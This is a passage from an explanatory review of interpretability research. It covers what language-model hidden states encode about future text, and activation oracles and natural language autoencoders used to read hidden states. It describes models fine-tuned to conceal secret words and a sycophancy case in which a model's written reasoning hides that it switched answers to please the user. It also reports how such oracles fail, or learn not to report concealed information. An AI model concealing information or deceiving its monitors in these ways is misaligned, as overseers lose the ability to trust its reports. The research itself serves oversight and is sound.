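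They scored each decoded paragraph by the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the real paragraph. For comparison, they gave Llama the first few tokens of the real paragraph without any of the text before it.

| What the paragraph is based on | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, transplanted | 0.43 |
| First five real tokens | 0.50 |
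| Hidden states, linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |
| The real paragraph, encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text. They compare the states with an oracle that sees a known number of future tokens but none of the preceding text. A hidden state is computed only from the preceding text, so it can match the oracle's score while containing different information. For example, the five tokens "The next step is to" reveal almost nothing about the subject, but the state may encode the subject well because the prompt gave the title of the piece and the topics to cover.

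The linear decoder seems to recover the topic and little else. A language model judge rated 76% of its paragraphs as being on a related subject or closer, compared with 51% for Llama given ten real tokens. But only 3% of the linear decoder's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 17% for Llama given five real tokens.

The full-prefix row is closer to a prefix-limited oracle. It shows what the same model writes when it is resampled with all the earlier text. Its score of 0.82 is below SONAR's 0.94, and much of the gap probably comes from random sampling. A researcher could measure how much a paragraph's first tokens determine the rest of it by adding them to the full prefix and recording the improvement. If the model sees those tokens without the prefix, the improvement also includes information that the earlier text would have supplied.

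Another experiment measured when the next topic becomes decodable. Gemma-2-9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on two assigned topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. Averaged over 20 pairs, the similarity between the text generated from the transplanted state and the second paragraph was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. The second topic was in the prompt all along, so the model had access to it well before it became decodable. Pochinkov and colleagues take the jump as a sign that the model is fairly short-sighted. Part of the jump may come from the method, because a state from the middle of a paragraph tends to make the model finish that paragraph first.

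### Features for later use

Even if a state predicts later text better than chance, training may not have shaped it to do so. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position t that is useless for the next token because it will help at a later position. In breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token happen to help later as well. For example, a feature for New York City at the word "in" would help a model predict "New", and would also let a probe predict "York".

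Wu and colleagues test this by removing the incentive to pre-cache. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error at every position. The error at position 10 depends partly on the hidden state at position 4, through attention, so training also adjusts how the model computes that earlier state. In myopic training, position 10 can still use the state at position 4, but its errors no longer affect how the model learns to compute it. The resulting increase in loss, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

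They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. When the switch is off, it must output xₙ. When the switch is on, it must output:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easy solution for a two-layer transformer is to compute sin(10xₙ) in the first layer at every position, then add up the ten earlier values in the second. But sin(10xₙ) is never useful at position n itself. The table gives the loss divided by the probability that the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

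| Chance that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

When the switch is on only 1% of the time, a stored sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, yet ordinary training produced models that computed the sine. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the first layer's output. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation.

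In ordinary language the effect was small. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch on 4.6 million short passages.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit remained without any incentive to pre-cache. A further test used a model trained to predict only the next token, with its earlier states taken from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little.

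The gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so they are a less direct test than training from scratch. They also don't show how much pre-caching today's far larger models do.

The myopia gap covers more than planning in the usual sense. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained small models on a task in which the second half of each sequence repeats whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. A good solution marks each token that directly follows an "A" so that a later position can find it. Myopic models could not learn the task. This marking counts as pre-caching, although it only records something about the past.

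Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may appear at others where it is not. Myopic training does not prevent this. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they examined squares that had no effect on the next legal move. Training signals through shared weights clearly influenced how the model represented those squares, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on the researchers' scale. The interval was 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching and included zero for direct next-move prediction.

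Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. An internal feature must cause the model to produce a particular later word or idea, and must also shape the text before it. For example, a feature for "accountant" meets both conditions if it causes the model to write that word and to write "an" instead of "a" before it. They found that planning ability increased with size in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

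### Measuring the horizon without a probe

Ordinary probes can fail to show clearly how far ahead a hidden state is informative. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model on sentences from an artificial grammar. They then trained a separate two-layer probe for each distance ahead, using every hidden state in the prefix as input. The probes were clearly better than random guessing only for the next token. When they predicted later hidden states instead of tokens, their errors were about the same at every distance.

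The researchers call these results inconclusive and argue that a probe's loss depends on how variable its target is. A probe for a constant is always right, even though the constant carries no information. This is a fair objection to raw loss, but subtracting the loss of a predictor with no input, as V-information does, gives the constant a score of zero. The token probes may also have been right. The grammar chooses among its rules at random, so the prefix may carry little information about tokens further ahead. Because the researchers wrote the grammar, someone could compute the exact ceiling for sentences drawn from it.

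Their alternative measure uses two compression networks instead of training a predictor for the future. One network compresses all the prefix's hidden states into one of 256 codes, and the other compresses the final-layer state at each later position into one of 64. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together, calculate the mutual information, and divide it by the largest value in the experiment.

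On the grammar, the result fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. It did not fall this way when the model had to find a path through a network of numbered points, given as a shuffled list of links. On the shorter version, where a path has two intermediate points, the prefix code shared more information with the state for the second point than with the state for the first, possibly because the model worked backwards from the goal.

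Mutual information between the prefix code and later codes need not come from planning, because a later state can also use the prefix directly through attention. Suppose a prompt is about blockchain, and the model does nothing in advance except encode that topic. The codes would still share information, because all of them reflect the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within an experiment.

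A second test on the same task has a better control. Each network contained two correct paths and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. On the short version, when the model had given one correct path, the prefix code shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with a decoy. On the long version, it shared 1.45 times as much. The prompt contained the links of both the other correct path and the decoy, so appearing in the prompt cannot explain the difference. The hidden states seem to reflect some computation about which paths reach the goal.

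### What the text alone predicts

Natural text rarely comes with a matched decoy, so researchers need a separate predictor to find out whether a hidden state adds anything to the prefix text. This predictor gets only the prefix text and is trained on the same examples to predict the same future text.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, using 2,000 stories written by four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. An event could have more than one label. Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event. The text-only predictors applied the same kind of probe to a separate model's embeddings of the story so far.

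The scores below are average precision for the next event. Average precision measures how well a predictor ranks events that have a label above those that do not. The last two columns follow from the differences Jung and colleagues report.

| Model that wrote the story | Hidden state | Better text-only predictor | Label frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 |
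| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.472 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 |

For all four models, the text-only predictor achieved more than half of the hidden states' improvement over label frequencies, so that much of the improvement need not reflect foresight. Hidden states predicted event types better than label frequencies did for at least four events ahead, but beyond the next event they were not significantly better than both text-only predictors.

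The annotating model was given the complete story when it marked where each event ended, so the choice of positions depends partly on later text. Both kinds of predictor share this advantage, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Other work also finds that hidden states add less when the baseline is good. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted how sensitive a model would be to shortcuts in physics problems and scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A probe scored 0.11 higher than a text classifier based on word frequencies. But adding hidden states to a trained combination of signals from outside the model's activations raised the score only from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for that gain just included zero. The paper recommends this kind of comparison as the default.

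### Why a hidden state might still do better

By the data processing inequality, a state contains no information about the future text beyond what is in the prefix and the model's weights. Someone with both could run the model many times to estimate the probability of every continuation. A text-only predictor doesn't have the weights, so there are several ways a state could predict the future text better.

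The state can reveal what this particular model tends to write. Two models may continue "Her favourite city is" differently, and those words don't show which one is writing. A text-only predictor can learn a model's general habits by training on that model's output, as it should in any fair comparison, but it may still fail to predict how the model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt.

The state may also hold more usable information than the text, because it can contain the result of a computation, such as a sum, that the text-only predictor cannot do. Or the text-only predictor may be weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer would be correct, and these predictions beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.118 AUROC. Across different questions, however, they did not beat every predictor that used the visible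 text.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) offers a way to separate the first of these explanations from the others. It also predicts whether a model will answer correctly, but it trains one probe on the target model's states and another on a different model's states for the same questions. Comparing the two probes distinguishes what can be decoded about a question from any model's states from what can be decoded only from the target's.

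For future text, one probe would read the target model's state and the other a second model's state, after both models have processed the same prefix. Both probes would learn to predict the target's continuation. The second model's states also reflect substantial computation, so they are a much stronger baseline than a text embedding. If the target's state predicts better and the second model is about as capable, the remaining advantage probably reflects the target's own tendencies. A very flexible probe could make the result harder to interpret by reconstructing the prompt from either state, a form of text inversion, and predicting from that.

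## Language models trained to answer questions about hidden states

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. They are very flexible probes because a researcher can ask a new question just by typing it, whereas an ordinary probe predicts one property, so each new question needs a new probe.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025, building on LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Training changes only a small set of extra weights added to this copy. To use the oracle, a researcher takes four steps:

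1. Run the target on a text and save its hidden states from one layer, at one position or many.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each saved state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved state to the oracle's own state at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle generate its answer in the usual way.

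If v is a saved state and h is the oracle's state at the placeholder, the third step is:

new state = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own state, so only the direction of v is preserved. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h at this layer instead of adding to it, the states at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

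| Training task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Predict the tokens before or after the saved states | 600,000 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is negative | 336,000 |
| Answer questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should adopt | 64,000 |

The best-known test uses Taboo, a word-guessing game. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues ran these copies on prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internal states. The oracle had trained only on states from the original model, before fine-tuning. It did better when it received just the state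 at the start of the assistant's turn instead of the states for the whole prompt.

The secret word is in the target's weights and not in its prompt, so the prefix ceiling needs a small change. Earlier sections treated the weights as fixed. When they differ between targets, the limit becomes:

I(H_t; Y) ≤ I(X≤t, W; Y)

where W stands for the weights. All 20 copies received the same prompts, so the text says nothing about which word is secret, and a predictor that had only the text would be right 5% of the time. The hidden states can contain up to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, about the word.

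### What it shares with a bidirectional encoder

An activation oracle is a causal transformer that takes another model's hidden states as input instead of the text. These states are injected at placeholders before the question, so the oracle can attend to all of them when it answers. Like a bidirectional encoder, it can combine information from many positions.

The prefix up to the last injected state limits an oracle's answer, as it does for any probe that combines positions. Current oracles can take in many states. For example, the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives states from every layer at up to 2,048 tokens.

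The oracle can also add its own computation. Anthropic, the AI company where several of Karvonen's co-authors work, gives the example of a target that has picked up various facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might infer this from those facts and answer "Irish". The answer would be correct and based on information in the states, but the target would not have represented the user as Irish. A linear probe is less likely to add such an inference because it can do so little computation.

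### Text inversion and the oracle's own knowledge

Suppose the target has processed "Her favourite city is Paris" and someone asks the oracle which country the city is in. The oracle might recover the word "Paris" from the target's states and supply "France" from its own training, whether or not those states encoded the country. Recovering the input and answering from it is called text inversion. Karvonen's training mix probably encourages this, because 60% of the examples train the oracle to predict nearby tokens.

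Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for both problems. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the LatentQA data, which makes it a more narrowly trained relative of Karvonen's oracles, and asked it factual questions about things named in the target's input. They compared it with two ways of answering that use only text:

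- An ordinary copy of Llama received the original text and the question.
- In the invert-then-answer baseline, one model reconstructed the text from the target's hidden states, and an ordinary copy of Llama answered from the reconstruction alone.

The table gives the share of correct answers. Both the LatentQA model and the inverter used states from layer 15.

| Question | Hidden states, LatentQA model | Reconstructed text, ordinary Llama | Original text, ordinary Llama |
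|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A model with no access to the target's states does just as well on average as the LatentQA model, so results on these questions can't show whether the LatentQA model worked by text inversion.

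Li and colleagues then tested whether the LatentQA model could report facts it could get only from the target. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people and gave it prompts containing a person's name. When the invented facts fitted the name's usual associations, the LatentQA model identified the person's country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version, they also made up the foods, countries and other answers, and the LatentQA model got none right.

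They also reversed the last test by teaching the made-up facts to the answering model but not the target. A model that reported only what the target's states contained should then score zero. The LatentQA model scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even those guesses used names that the target had never encountered.

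Karvonen's more broadly trained oracles did somewhat better on shuffled facts, scoring about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open models scored about 5%. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to the oracle. When asked directly, the open targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so their states may not have encoded the facts in a general form.

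*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses invert-then-answer as its method. One model reconstructs text from the target's final state without access to the question, and a second model answers from that text. A researcher can then compare the reconstruction with the real input to find where an error arose. However, the second model can still answer from its own knowledge.

### Tests in which text inversion cannot help

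In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the Qwen3 oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. The oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks where recovering the text does not reveal the answer.

In the first task, mental arithmetic, the target received a problem and the oracle had to predict the answer before the target had written any of it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

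The second task concerned sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. Jakkli and colleagues found questions on which the target answered A, but switched to B after a hint about what the user preferred. When it switched, its written reasoning justified B without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart. Its AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe trained for this task scored 0.77. The probe's score is probably too high because it was measured on examples the probe had trained on. The oracle's score is imprecise because the test used only ten prompts with the hint and ten without. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13.

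In the third task, the target worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. The oracle received states from neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to", which appeared in both versions. It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

The oracles did better at explaining why a target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and this fell to 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the reasoning to change the cause while keeping the tokens at the probed positions the same. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed correctly, but the phrase "units digit" appeared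 just before the probed tokens. All the correct changes similarly repeated a keyword from near the probed tokens.

Jakkli and colleagues measured the oracle's own knowledge by asking it about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more without injected states than with them. They recommend also testing every future oracle without injected states.

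In a more encouraging experiment, they added a vector for "pirate" to the target's hidden states, weakly enough that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model given only the text did not.

### Better training and stricter controls

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, published in June 2026, argues that many of these failures are fixable. It replaces the LatentQA data with questions about the target's own reasoning. A language model splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first but might be answerable from the target's hidden states over that text. The new oracles also train on text that the target wrote and receive states from five neighbouring layers, injected more strongly than before.

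These changes raised the average score on AObench, a new set of tests for oracles, from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. The new questions produced the largest single gain. The score for avoiding false details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also attributes much of the poor performance on sycophancy to a bias towards answering "No". On its version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, calculated by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy. But the bias can't explain the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues found, because that was already an AUROC. Differences between the prompts, targets or injected positions may have mattered more.

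Injecting states from more positions helped the original oracle explain why a target was about to change course. Its average correctness score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the final state to 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than the score of a language model given the full text. But more states also make the text easier to reconstruct, which could account for part of the improvement.

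One AObench test places the same tokens after different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that recovers only the tokens at the injected positions would fail this test. The test doesn't fully rule out text inversion, because a hidden state can also encode the earlier text, which the oracle could then recover.

A stronger control would be to train a copy of the model on the same questions, giving it the full earlier text instead of the hidden states. The copy could compute similar states from that text. In an early run, this copy performed about as well as the oracle, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the result as too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would offer little advantage to someone who can already read the text, but it could still help locate information in a particular state. The paper's oracles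 for narrow tasks also matched linear probes but did not clearly outperform them.

The best way to rule out text inversion is to keep the whole text the same and change the target's weights. Researchers have done this with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbalizer model describes a hidden state h in a short paragraph, and a reconstructor model, trained together with it, turns the paragraph back into a vector ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², so the paragraph has to carry information about the state. Unlike an activation oracle, the verbalizer is not asked a question.

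*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied verbalizers for four base models to fine-tuned copies of those models. Each copy had learned to conceal one word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". The three copies of each base model received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. The verbalizer named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the prompt positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

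Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies. The information must have come from the target's weights through its hidden states. The Irish-user problem remains, because the states might encode only night and tides, for example, and the verbalizer might infer "moon" from them.

A description based on real information can still contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that as these autoencoders train, their descriptions become more useful for predicting the target's behaviour but also include more claims that the context does not support. Training the descriptions to distinguish whole distributions of states, instead of reconstructing one state at a time, preserved this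 usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

### When an oracle fails to report what is there

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model one wants to inspect can make the oracle worse at reporting what the researcher is looking for. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each copy's hidden states. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the secret word, for target models that were trained only on the word game and would give hints.

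| States used to train the oracle | Exact word | Exact word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle was worse at detecting the secret word whose states it had been trained on. When a target had learned to conceal both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" states gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on "moon" states did the opposite. The oracles may have learned to ignore traces of the secret word because these were present throughout training but never helped to answer the training questions.

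A linear probe on one of the oracle's late layers still identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva also removed the oracle's extra weights from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored the secret word's probability the most, which suggests that the oracle had the information but had learned not to output it.

The effect was smaller for targets trained to refuse questions about the secret, where all the oracles did worse.

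### Judging how far to trust an answer

Activation oracles usually give an answer even when the injected states don't support one, so a measure of confidence would be useful. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five such measures on four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 trials for each measure and oracle. A measure is well calibrated if, for instance, answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. AUROC here shows how well a measure separates correct answers from wrong ones. The ranges below cover the four oracles.

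| Source of the confidence | Accuracy of the answers | AUROC of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words (forced choice) | 53–65% | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probabilities of labels such as "high" and "very high" | 22–43% | 0.635–0.813 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.404–0.531 |

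The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless, and one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. But the probabilities that the same oracles gave to a fixed set of confidence labels helped separate right answers from wrong ones, so the oracles contained some information about uncertainty.

Forced choice also improved the answers themselves. When the oracles wrote freely, most of their wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Forced choice excludes these words, which otherwise take probability away from the correct answer.

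The answer format affects oracle-based estimates of how much information a hidden state contains. For Qwen3-8B, the same oracle reading the same states was 41.4% accurate with free answers and 64.6% accurate with forced choice. By Fano's inequality, the free-answer accuracy implies that the injected states held at least 0.85 of the 4.32 bits needed to identify the word. The forced-choice accuracy raises this lower bound to 1.88 bits.

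Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown secret does not have. When there is no such list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling the oracle repeatedly and using the level of agreement as the measure of confidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested a similar filter on secret words, keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% for single answers to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter.

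## From decodable to used

A correct answer from an activation oracle, like a high score from any other probe, does not show that the model itself uses the information. When researchers say that a model uses some information, they can mean any of these:

- One of the model's components, such as an attention head, could extract it.
- The model's output layer exposes it.
- Changing it changes what the model does.

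Only the last is a causal claim. The others are easier to measure, and researchers may be tempted to treat them as evidence for the causal claim.

### What an attention head could extract

A probe may extract more or less information than the model's own components can. Pimentel and colleagues therefore propose giving a probe the same form as the component it stands in for. For syntax, which relates words to one another, they chose an attention head.

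Their attentional probe has a query matrix and a key matrix, as a real head does, but they train both from scratch on BERT's frozen states. The probe's attention weights score every possible link between two words. The probability of a dependency tree is then:

p(tree) = (product of the weights of its links) / (sum of that product over all possible trees)

The probe that extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the tree extracted only 23 bits when it had to use one matrix for both queries and keys. Sharing the matrix forces the score from "dog" to "barked" to equal the score from "barked" to "dog". Hewitt and Manning's structural probe has the same symmetry, so it probably underestimates what an attention head could extract.

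Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the formula. None of the heads produced trees that strongly resembled the correct ones. So although a single head could extract most of the tree from BERT's states, none seems to do so. The experiment doesn't rule out that several heads each use part of the tree.

What one attention head at one layer could extract is an upper bound on what it does extract, although a trained probe may underestimate that bound. The bound doesn't apply to the whole model, which has many heads and layers. For a causal transformer, the probe would also need the causal mask.

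### What the output layer exposes

A language model's output layer is a matrix, called the unembedding, that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this matrix to a state from a middle layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the logit lens with a linear probe at every layer. Both predict the next token of a known text. Each gets a score for how far it improves on a predictor that has only the overall token frequencies:

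D = loss from frequencies alone − linear probe's loss

U = loss from frequencies alone − logit lens's loss

D estimates the V-information for linear probes. If the three losses are 8, 5 and 9 nats, D is 8 − 5 = 3 nats and U is 8 − 9 = −1 nat. U can be negative because nobody has fitted the lens to these states.

In an ordinary model, D was positive from the early layers on, while U began below zero and caught up later. Dai and colleagues warn that the early gap arises partly because the unembedding is not suited to how early states are arranged, so the gap does not mean that the model fails to use the information.

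Changes during training are easier to interpret. Dai and colleagues trained a model on some maths problems but not others. They also used reinforcement learning methods that reward a model for reconstructing reference solutions, which can help detect whether a problem was in the training data. D changed by no more than about 0.1 nats in every trained model, while the reinforcement learning methods lowered U by up to about 0.8 nats. With one of these methods, U fell about 0.2 nats less at the final layer for problems in the training data, and D showed no comparable difference. Comparing only probe scores before and after training would have missed most of what changed.

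Dai and colleagues call U the "used information score", but that name is too strong for a middle layer. The lens skips every layer between that one and the output, so information that a later attention head depends on may score zero. For example, the state at "man" might encode the odds that the word is a noun or a verb in a form that helps the model interpret later words but does not favour any particular next token.

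### Removing and replacing information

To find out whether information affects the output, a researcher has to change it and let the model continue. A common way to remove a property is:

1. Save the hidden states for many labelled texts, at one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and note the directions on which it relies.
3. Subtract each state's component along those directions.
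4. Train a new probe on the edited states. If it still does better than guessing, remove its directions too, and repeat.
5. Run the rest of the model from the edited states and compare its output with the original.

If P is the matrix that picks out a state's component along the chosen directions, removal gives:

new state = h − P h

Replacement takes that component from a second text, the donor, in which the property has a different value:

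new state = h + P (h_donor − h)

Suppose a state is (3, 4), the donor's state is (−2, 7), and the probe relies only on the first number. Removal gives (0, 4) and replacement gives (−2, 4). Replacement has the advantage of inserting a value the model actually produces, although the model may never produce the pair (−2, 4).

Two common variations are steering and attention knockout. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state, without a donor. Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another by setting a single attention score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does.

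In a causal transformer, an edit at position t can affect outputs only at t and later positions. An edit after the last layer can affect only the prediction of the next token, because later positions attend to states from lower layers.

### Information that a model encodes without needing it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the removal procedure to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT could still identify the word at each position. Before removal, it was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768 available.

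| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
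| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage caused by removing a property.

The result for parts of speech is convincing because removing random directions did much less damage. The result for dependency labels is not convincing, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the state, whichever directions they are. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count dependency labels among the important properties.

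These figures come from a test in which BERT received the word it had to identify. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy on the phrase data was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore rely slightly on phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from context. With masking, removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by exactly as much as removing random directions.

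In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied how a model comes to encode information it does not need. They trained sentence encoders, older networks without attention, to decide whether one sentence implies another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense. For one encoder design, the probe was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.1% when the same design was trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

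Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the researchers started the same design from random word vectors, tense accuracy fell from 78.3% to 62.9%. Large language models also learn many things from their training text that a given task doesn't require, so a high probe score on that task is weak evidence that the model uses the information.

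### Brackets, depth and the top of the stack

The question is easier to study in a formal language, because a researcher can calculate every relevant property exactly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets.

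In the sequence `( [ { } ]`, one bracket is still open, so the depth is 1. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, here `(`, and only `)` can close it. Sharma and colleagues also considered the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

They measured how often the models chose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The base models were right at least 98.2% of the time. The table shows how different edits changed this accuracy. The distance results are for a base model, and the others are for harder versions of the task with up to 40 types of bracket.

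| Edit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove depth from the hidden states | None |
| Remove the two main directions for distance | None |
| Remove two random directions | −19.7 points |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 points |
| Block attention to a random bracket | −1.4 points |

Distance is a poor example of a decodable property, because its probe had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values and larger errors than always guessing the average. Depth is a better example, since a linear probe explained 71% to 89% of its variation on the harder versions. But the right closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack, so this accuracy score could easily miss a use of depth. For example, a model might use depth to recognise that it has reached the maximum and must close a bracket.

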